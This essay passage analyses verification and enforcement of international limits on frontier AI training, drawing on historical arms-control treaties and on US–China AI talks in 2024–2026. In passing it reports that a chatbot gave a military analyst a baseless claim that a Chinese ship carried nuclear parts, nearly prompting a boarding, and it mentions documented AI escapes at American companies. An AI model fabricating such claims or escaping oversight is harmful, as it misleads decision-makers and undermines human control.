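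But checking an alarm leaves less time to respond. In month 18 of Gan's example, the follower needs 7.1 months to catch up. If inspectors took four months to notice something suspicious and two more to investigate it, the leader would have about five weeks to restart. A government that feared being too late might act on the first alarm, and its rival, knowing this, might strike or race first. AI Frontiers warns of such a spiral under MAIM, where the first response is sabotage.

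The safest early responses are those a government can reverse. It could demand an inspection, or it could stop chip deliveries or suspend access to rented computing power, then restore them if the suspicion proved wrong. It could also prepare to resume frontier training without actually resuming it, so that it could respond faster later. Resuming training is harder to reverse because the knowledge gained can't be taken back, and a missile strike on a data centre might lead to war even if the government later apologised.

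A confirmed violation might not have to end the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violating country could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. This could work after a small breach that gave the country little advantage, particularly if a company had acted without permission. If the government itself had run a secret project, inspectors would also have to convince the other side that there wasn't a second one.

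## What past arms-control agreements show

Rival governments faced the problems of secret projects and late responses long before AI, and they have seldom solved them by agreement. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, mostly without agreed limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why two hostile countries so seldom reach a deal. Both should want one, since they could stop building weapons, keep the same balance of power and save the money.

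### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation for why arms-control agreements are rare, fear of cheating, is incomplete. A government can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect its military sites, but inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating without putting the inspected country in danger. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

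In their model, one country decides whether to arm secretly while the other watches. An attempt costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the watching country notices it with probability τ. S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and G is how much better off a cheat would be if it armed successfully than if its rival caught and punished it. Leaving out the lower weight that the model gives to later payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating if

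[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward for compliance that a cheating country can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the watching country needs at least an 11 percent chance of detecting it. If the cheating country can arm twice as fast, the required chance of detection rises to 38 percent.

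The inequality sets a minimum for how much the monitoring country must see. There is also a maximum, because a country that learned too much would do better to use that knowledge to attack or out-arm its rival. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether the rival was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however quickly a cheating country could arm. But Coe and Vaynman treat inspections as almost free, so their model leaves out the monitoring costs that eventually make the pause in Gan's example collapse.

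The theory predicts that rivals will limit weapons they can already monitor by spying. They will limit other weapons only if inspections are safe enough for both sides, and will otherwise keep arming.

### Battleships but not aircraft

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their largest warships. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Spies could miss a small excess in a ship's weight, but such an excess made little difference to the balance of power.

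The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors had successfully checked such limits in Germany after its defeat in 1918, but Britain refused inspections at home because they would have revealed how little war material it had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. American officials feared that inspections would show Japan how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

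The Washington treaty's naval limits saved money on battleships for over a decade, but the navies competed in cruisers until a second treaty limited those in 1930. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed two years later. Good information about one another's shipyards could not preserve the treaty once Japan no longer wanted it.

### The Baruch Plan

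In 1946 the United States proposed a far more ambitious plan to control nuclear technology. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, designed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and control every facility needed to make a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

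The order of the steps caused much of the trouble with the Baruch Plan. Soviet uranium would be surveyed early on, while the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan asked Moscow to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that any staged agreement has a similar problem, because each stage helps one side more than the other.

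The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption.

No inspection scheme could have satisfied both governments. The Americans wanted extensive access, and Stalin considered foreign inspectors a threat. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that he did approve a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. But the bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, and Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the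 bomb.

This history counts against McGuire's argument that a larger lead would make China more willing to accept limits. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union responded by hurrying to build its own bomb, which it first tested in 1949. The monopoly also made American officials less interested in a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many of them expected it to last for years and worried little about an arms race. McGuire could reply that Stalin had the means to catch up, while a China without American chips might not. Zaidi and Dafoe also think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it.

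Baruch's plan also had a technical weakness. It relied on uranium being rare, but prospectors had found much more of it by the 1950s (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Controlling the mines would then no longer have been enough to control who could build a bomb. An AI agreement that depends on scarce chips could fail similarly if other countries learned to make the chips or if developers needed far fewer of them.

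### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. The agreement did not limit either side's weapons or require inspections. Both governments used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their forces were doing. It is the closest precedent for the planned AI incident channel.

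The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. Earlier talks had failed because the United States insisted on inspections and the Soviet Union rejected them as espionage, according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections. But Moscow would allow only two or three, and Washington wanted more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

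The negotiators avoided the disagreement by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Each country could use its own instruments to detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water, so neither had to admit inspectors. After narrowing the treaty, they finished it in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

No government has clearly broken the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The most significant possible exception is the Vela incident, a suspected nuclear test in 1979 for which the evidence is mixed. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and tested more often than before.

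McGuire uses these two agreements to argue that a frightening crisis has to come before countries will make a deal, but slightly overstates the case by saying that earlier nuclear talks had produced "zero substantive results". The United States and the Soviet Union had suspended testing from 1958 to 1961, and in 1959 they signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent and let members inspect one another's bases. The Cuban crisis did make both leaders more willing to compromise. But they still could not agree on inspections, and they reached a test-ban treaty only by choosing a limit that didn't require them.

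### Counting missiles

American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972 with SALT I, the first of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which had become good enough to count missile silos. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, limited each country to two sites for defence against such missiles, a limit later reduced to one. Both agreements banned interfering with the other side's satellites or deliberately hiding what they were meant to monitor.

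SALT I limited launchers but not warheads per missile. Both countries responded by fitting missiles with several warheads, so their arsenals kept growing while they obeyed the treaty. Better training methods could similarly undermine a limit on AI computing power by letting developers build more capable systems without exceeding it.

The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. The treaty ended in 2002 because the United States wanted to build missile defences and withdrew after giving six months' notice, not because of secret cheating.

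Satellites were less useful for monitoring medium-range missiles, which were smaller and travelled on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on them. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held secrets about stealth aircraft and radar.

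Two changes made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty possible in 1987. The Americans designed a narrower inspection, in which a sensor at the gate of one missile factory could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Under the treaty, both countries destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total.

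The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) and its successor of 2010, New START, extended inspections to long-range weapons. Each side declared where its missiles and bombers were, and the other checked a limited number of sites each year. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the methods as simple, mostly counting and measuring. The host country opened a missile's nose and put soft covers over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so each country still relied on its satellites and spies to look for hidden ones.

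Baker finds only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, during its war in Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026. The inspection methods had not failed, but they depended on Russia's consent.

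### Nuclear inspectors and Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology. They must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations. The agency spent about $150 million on this work in 2022.

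The International Atomic Energy Agency schedules inspections every one, three or twelve months, based on its estimate of how long a country would need to turn each type of stolen material into a weapon. Inspectors aim for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the theft of the most sensitive material. The same reasoning applies in Gan's model, where faster breakout requires more frequent findings. Critics say the nuclear schedule is out of date because modern equipment enriches uranium faster.

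Iraq exposed a much larger gap in the treaty's inspections. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors learned that it had come close to making a bomb and had done some of the work in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. The original system covered declared sites and gave inspectors little power to look for secret ones. Baker explains that the system's designers had expected intelligence agencies to report hidden plants and had thought most countries incapable of building them. Many governments had also considered wider access an unacceptable intrusion.

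The near miss led to a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location at short notice. Each country has to accept it separately, and many have not. Even where it applies, the agency can be slow. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted the protocol had undeclared nuclear activities.

According to Baker, seven members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty pursued nuclear weapons, but none acquired them while still a member. North Korea came closest. Inspectors discovered in the early 1990s that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but diplomacy failed to stop its weapons program. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but governments have to decide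 how to respond.

Iraq is also the best example of inspections endangering the country that accepts them. During the 1990s the United States wanted inspectors to prove that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, but it was also trying to overthrow him. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and the security office that protected him, and the CIA had placed its own people in the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his life, while American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Iraq had none by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003. If China refused to open a data centre to inspectors, the refusal would similarly be weak evidence that it was hiding a banned training run.

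### A treaty that the Soviet Union broke from the start

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, so it lost little by signing.

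The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and learned more only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

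Coe and Vaynman don't discuss this treaty, but its failure to limit weapons effectively fits their theory. Laboratories are small, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so satellite images could not show which a laboratory was making. For thorough inspections, inspectors would have had to enter pharmaceutical companies and military research centres.

Dodge and Hochberg fear this outcome from an AI agreement. It also shows the risk of treaties that merely declare a principle. The understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions resembles this convention more than START, because neither side can observe a breach.

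Stronger inspection powers in a treaty don't always help. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows members to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country, but as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, none has taken place. A government may hesitate to demand one because it could reveal its intelligence sources or wrongly accuse a rival.

### Ships at sea and the ozone layer

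Some useful agreements do not limit weapons. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed one another at close range, and several collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers from the two countries met privately each year to discuss violations. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, and the meetings continued even when relations deteriorated in the early 1980s.

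Both navies benefited from the rules immediately, and each could see right away if the other broke them. An AI agreement could copy the annual meetings, with technical staff reviewing incidents away from the press. The main rules would be harder to copy because a company attacked by an AI agent may not know who is running the agent, whereas a captain knows whose ship is too close.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental treaty rather than an arms-control agreement, governments restricted a profitable commercial technology. The treaty limited ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later amendments phased most of them out. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, came to support international limits as it worked on substitutes. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with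 countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and later helped pay for their transition.

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have eliminated nearly all production of the ozone-depleting chemicals it bans. When some producers cheated, scientists detected it by measuring the atmosphere. They found that emissions of one banned gas had risen after 2012 and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after they published the findings and the Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers.

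### What the lasting agreements had in common

The table rates each agreement on five conditions that might help it last, and the bottom row does the same for a limit on frontier AI training. The ratings are rough judgements. Breakout means a breach large enough to change the balance of power, so it doesn't apply to the hotline or the rules for ships.

| Agreement | Breach easy to notice | Small military loss | Slow breakout | Prior crisis | Side benefit |
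|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Market for substitutes |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Safer crews |
| Hotline | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | None needed |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less fallout |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Lower spending |
| INF Treaty and START | With inspectors | Partly | Yes | Partly | Lower spending |
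| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lower spending |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Civilian nuclear technology |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Yes | No | No | Little |
| Baruch Plan | With inspectors | No | Partly | Yes | Civilian nuclear technology |
| Limit on frontier AI training | Large sites only | No | No | Not yet | Fewer accidents |

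A prior crisis seems to matter less to reaching an agreement than McGuire suggests. The Baruch Plan failed despite the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and SALT I came a decade after the Cuban missile crisis, once satellites could verify compliance. Crises have been more effective at overcoming particular objections, such as those to inspections. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, governments accepted inspections they had considered too intrusive, and the Cuban crisis led Khrushchev to offer a few inspections where he had allowed none.

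Whether a rival could notice a breach looks more important. Every agreement in the table that clearly restrained the superpowers' forces covered something that satellites, distant instruments or inspectors could detect. It also helped when building forces beyond an agreement's limits was slow, because the other side then had years to respond. Governments also tended to give up things they could spare. The two superpowers could still destroy each other after SALT I, the INF Treaty and START, so a modest violation would not have changed much.

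Governments choose to limit the weapons that are easiest to limit, so the success of the naval treaty doesn't show that more careful diplomacy could have limited aircraft too.

Side benefits helped sustain support for some agreements. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration pursued the ABM Treaty for disarmament, stability and American advantage at once, so officials who disagreed about its purpose could all support it. Cameron (2020) adds in *What History Can Teach* that both superpowers used arms control to protect their dominance over other countries. An American and Chinese agreement to keep advanced AI from everyone else might appeal to both governments for that reason, though it would make other countries more suspicious.

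### How far the comparison with AI holds

Baker makes the most detailed case that nuclear experience is useful for AI. The argument covers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it relies on features built into those chips to record what they do. Baker compares the likely objections with ones that nuclear negotiators overcame:

- Secrecy: the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were, and countries let inspectors and cameras near sensitive uranium centrifuges.
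- Cost: rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centres would cost no more, or roughly the same, as nuclear inspections already do.
- Lack of precedent: nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and gained wider powers later, so a limited AI system could also grow.

The conclusion depends on engineers first developing chip features that are secure, affordable and able to protect secrets. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI but recommends preparing for inspections of AI developers, so the work doesn't read as a defence of the company's interests.

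Baker also reports that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. As Baker partly acknowledges, this is limited evidence that the systems work, because few countries are known to have tried to cheat under them and any undetected violations would be missing from the record.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, while no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to agreements about what a model can do or how an army uses it, but a weaker one to limits on chips or training runs, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

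Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, but private companies build most AI, and it already has great economic value. Additional nuclear weapons also become less useful once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, so a nuclear power that had reached that point could accept a limit. Nobody has found a point at which more AI would stop being valuable, so neither the United States nor China has reason to think it has enough.

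Private companies' involvement does not in itself prevent an agreement. Nuclear inspectors regularly visit private power stations. When other countries worried that inspections would hurt their nuclear industries, the nuclear powers volunteered to open their own civilian plants to inspection too. The Montreal Protocol restricted private companies directly. However, DuPont could sell a replacement for the chemicals it gave up, while an AI company that gave up building a better model would have no substitute to sell.

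AI's general usefulness is harder to deal with. AI models are more like the aircraft of the 1920s than the battleships, since a factory or data centre can change from civilian to military work without looking different. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers could have solved the verification problem for motorised armies by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but no government would have accepted such a ban. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the same method when it restricts nearly all large-scale training, whatever its purpose. That makes compliance easier to check, but it also explains why the treaty's restrictions are so broad.

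Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easiest at civilian sites in open societies, where inspectors would learn little of military value. They point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not military bases. An AI agreement might similarly begin with commercial data centres, but these contain valuable model weights and some are also used for government work, so even they would be sensitive.

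The largest difference between AI and the weapons covered by past agreements is how fast AI changes. Fleets and missile silos changed slowly enough for spies and satellites to track them, but better algorithms could make a limit on AI training obsolete within a year or two. The comparison with nuclear weapons is more encouraging on supply, because so few companies can make the best AI chips.

### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

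Baker's history supports cautious optimism. Early nuclear officials would have regarded surprise inspections as a violation of national sovereignty, yet inspectors now make them routinely. The United States and the Soviet Union first checked compliance by satellite, then allowed inspections of medium-range missiles and only later of their most important weapons. This suggests that an AI incident channel or a shared test could lead to stricter measures. But American and Soviet negotiators took nearly twenty years to get from SALT I to START I, and developers may build much more powerful AI well before a similar process could finish.

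The Soviet Union was a hostile power with very different aims from the United States, and it still destroyed its medium-range missiles under American inspection. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, considers meaningful arms control between the United States and its rivals impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order and they want to change it. The Soviet case doesn't support a claim that broad. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, good enough monitoring can sustain an agreement whatever a rival's ambitions are.

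A related criticism has more evidence behind it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the United States is slow to confront violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and that it keeps complying long after the other side has stopped. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty after it found the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, and it took five years to leave the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it.

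Those delays did little lasting damage, because neither the radar nor the new missile threatened America's ability to retaliate. An AI pause would allow much less delay, because the time to respond in Gan's main example is never more than a year.

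## What the two governments have agreed and whether each would keep its word

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI several times since 2024. Their promises so far are short, carry no penalties and leave the important terms undefined, so it is hard to tell whether either government has kept them.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that a technology director from the National Security Council and a State Department envoy led the American side, and that China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America. The two governments issued separate accounts and reached no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China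 Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The United States gave up nothing, since it had announced the same policy for its own weapons in 2022, but China had never said this publicly. Neither country can check whether the other is complying. Even after the Beijing summit of May 2026, Asia Society still called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

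The talks stopped after the first round in Geneva. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the standstill to the start of Trump's second term, when a planned second round never reached the agenda. The change of president can't be the whole explanation, because Biden also held no second round in his last eight months in office. Asia Society mainly blames the choice of participants. Diplomats and White House generalists ran the talks without the agencies that could test frontier models or had authority over them.

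### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American list of results, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), covers Iran, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry, but not AI.

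American officials did talk about AI, though only in interviews. Trump told reporters that the leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and ranked it among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The Next Web pointed out that the governments had not said what the guardrails would cover, and that the meeting had produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

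The White House may have left AI off the list because it did not want to be held to any commitments. The list was also meant to show American farmers and workers what Trump had won for them, so AI may simply not have fit.

### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng for eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. According to Huxiu, China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first formal dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

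This time both governments published nearly the same text. They agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese versions. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version uses "AI" throughout, and the Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The name hardly matters, but the White House announced an agreement that does not appear in China's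 text.

A larger gap is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. American press reports retold by Huxiu mention a threshold of a "serious national security threat", such as an attack on critical infrastructure, but not who would decide whether an event met it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the hotline was still a concept. Huxiu's commentator thinks China's main worry is that the United States would write the definition alone.

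### A faulty report about a Chinese ship

Two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of an AI system's error. In Huxiu's retelling, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled before a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the operation called off.

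CNN's report relies on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

Huxiu's commentator attributes the incident channel to the near miss. The timing is consistent with that, but neither government has connected the two, and plans for official AI talks had been public since July. The channel would also have been of limited use in that case. The Americans believed their report, so they would have seen no AI incident to declare, and they would have been very unlikely to warn China before a surprise boarding. A call afterwards could have helped them explain that the boarding was a mistake rather than a deliberate challenge.

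If the account is accurate, it also shows a weakness in promises of human control. People were involved at every stage of this operation, from the analyst who asked the question to the officers who sent the aircraft, but the boarding was prevented only because one person decided to check the chatbot's work.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit would advance the dialogue. He said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

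Trump and Xi met on 19 November and published no joint text on AI. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The understanding on military decisions comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), did not find it in any of the written statements released after the talks. Bessent also described it in two different ways. He first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said, as quoted by AsiaOne, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that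 chose and attacked a single vehicle without human involvement would break the first rule but probably not the second.

It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. On 8 October, the Chinese Foreign Ministry refused to give a date or say who would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the session. If there was no session, the two governments missed the only deadline in their AI agreement.

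| Meeting | What both governments published | What only one side said |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed the risks of AI | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing significant |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI | China: the presidents agreed to a dialogue. United States, in interviews: a protocol against misuse by non-state groups |
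| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | United States: both sides would say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No joint text on AI | United States, in spoken remarks: guardrails are needed, and humans must be involved in military decisions. China: AI must stay under human control |

### What China wants from the talks

Chinese officials want to be treated as equals and want other countries involved. On 28 September Guo said that the United Nations should be central to governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In July, China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. According to Huxiu, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, while the United States, Europe and Japan stayed away. When a reporter asked in November about an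 American pact with nine countries on AI supply chains, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", according to 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). In a large international body, most members would have no frontier developers of their own, and the American lead would count for less than in talks between two countries.

Each government has told its own public that the other agreed to talk out of weakness. Bessent said in May that the Chinese were willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September talks, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the advantage.

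Before the September talks, China Central Television published a post that attacked Anthropic by name. It asked negotiators to separate security threats from commercial competition, and asked the United States to show first that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. That proposal goes further than the exchange of testing methods Bessent has described.

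*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, gave more detail. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that time had been short in September and that they hoped to make progress on specific issues in November. The two sides could agree on how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen to a government that fails to do so. A Chinese request for binding rules would be notable, but such rules would place little burden on China at present, because the best-documented escapes so far happened at American companies and Americans would have done most of the reporting.

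At the launch of the new organisation, Xi himself said that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Chinese officials have also included the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their national safety framework. But Asia Society finds that no Chinese agency has clear power to assess the risks of frontier models, even though at least eight ministries and other bodies have a stake in the matter. The government already makes companies register their models, so it could probably impose a limit on frontier training if Xi wanted one, but it has not announced any.

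### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Chinese leaders want to lead in AI. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recent policy is mostly about using the technology. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, calls for 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

Chinese businesses have a similar emphasis. In August 2026 RAND classified 1,181 AI companies in the two countries, according to Huxiu. Of the American companies, 61 percent worked in software, while 30 percent of the Chinese companies worked in manufacturing and 24 percent on ground robots. But 19 percent of the companies in each country were building foundation models, the large general models from which superintelligence would most likely come. Some Chinese executives say openly that superintelligence is their aim. Alibaba's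 chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the ultimate goal in September 2025.

The best evidence that the two governments are not racing is how Beijing has treated Nvidia's H200 chips. Chinese officials restricted imports of them to help domestic chipmakers. A government that thought the next two years would decide who dominated the world would probably let its companies buy every chip they could get, so the restrictions make more sense if Beijing expects the competition to last for decades. American private investment in AI is also about 23 times China's, according to Fudan University, although that figure leaves out Chinese state money.

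For now, the evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' judgement that the Chinese government is not determined to reach superintelligence first. It does not rule out a secret military programme, and the policy could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company was close to superintelligence.

That judgement is compatible with Bessent's statement that "the Chinese won't pause", because a country that wants AI for its factories also has a reason to refuse a pause, particularly one that would keep it behind. But the United States has not publicly offered China a pause.

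### China's record

The closest precedent for the present talks is a 2015 agreement on hacking. During Xi's state visit that September, he and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain (The White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2015). They also set up a hotline and a regular dialogue between ministers, much as Trump and Xi did for AI eleven years later.

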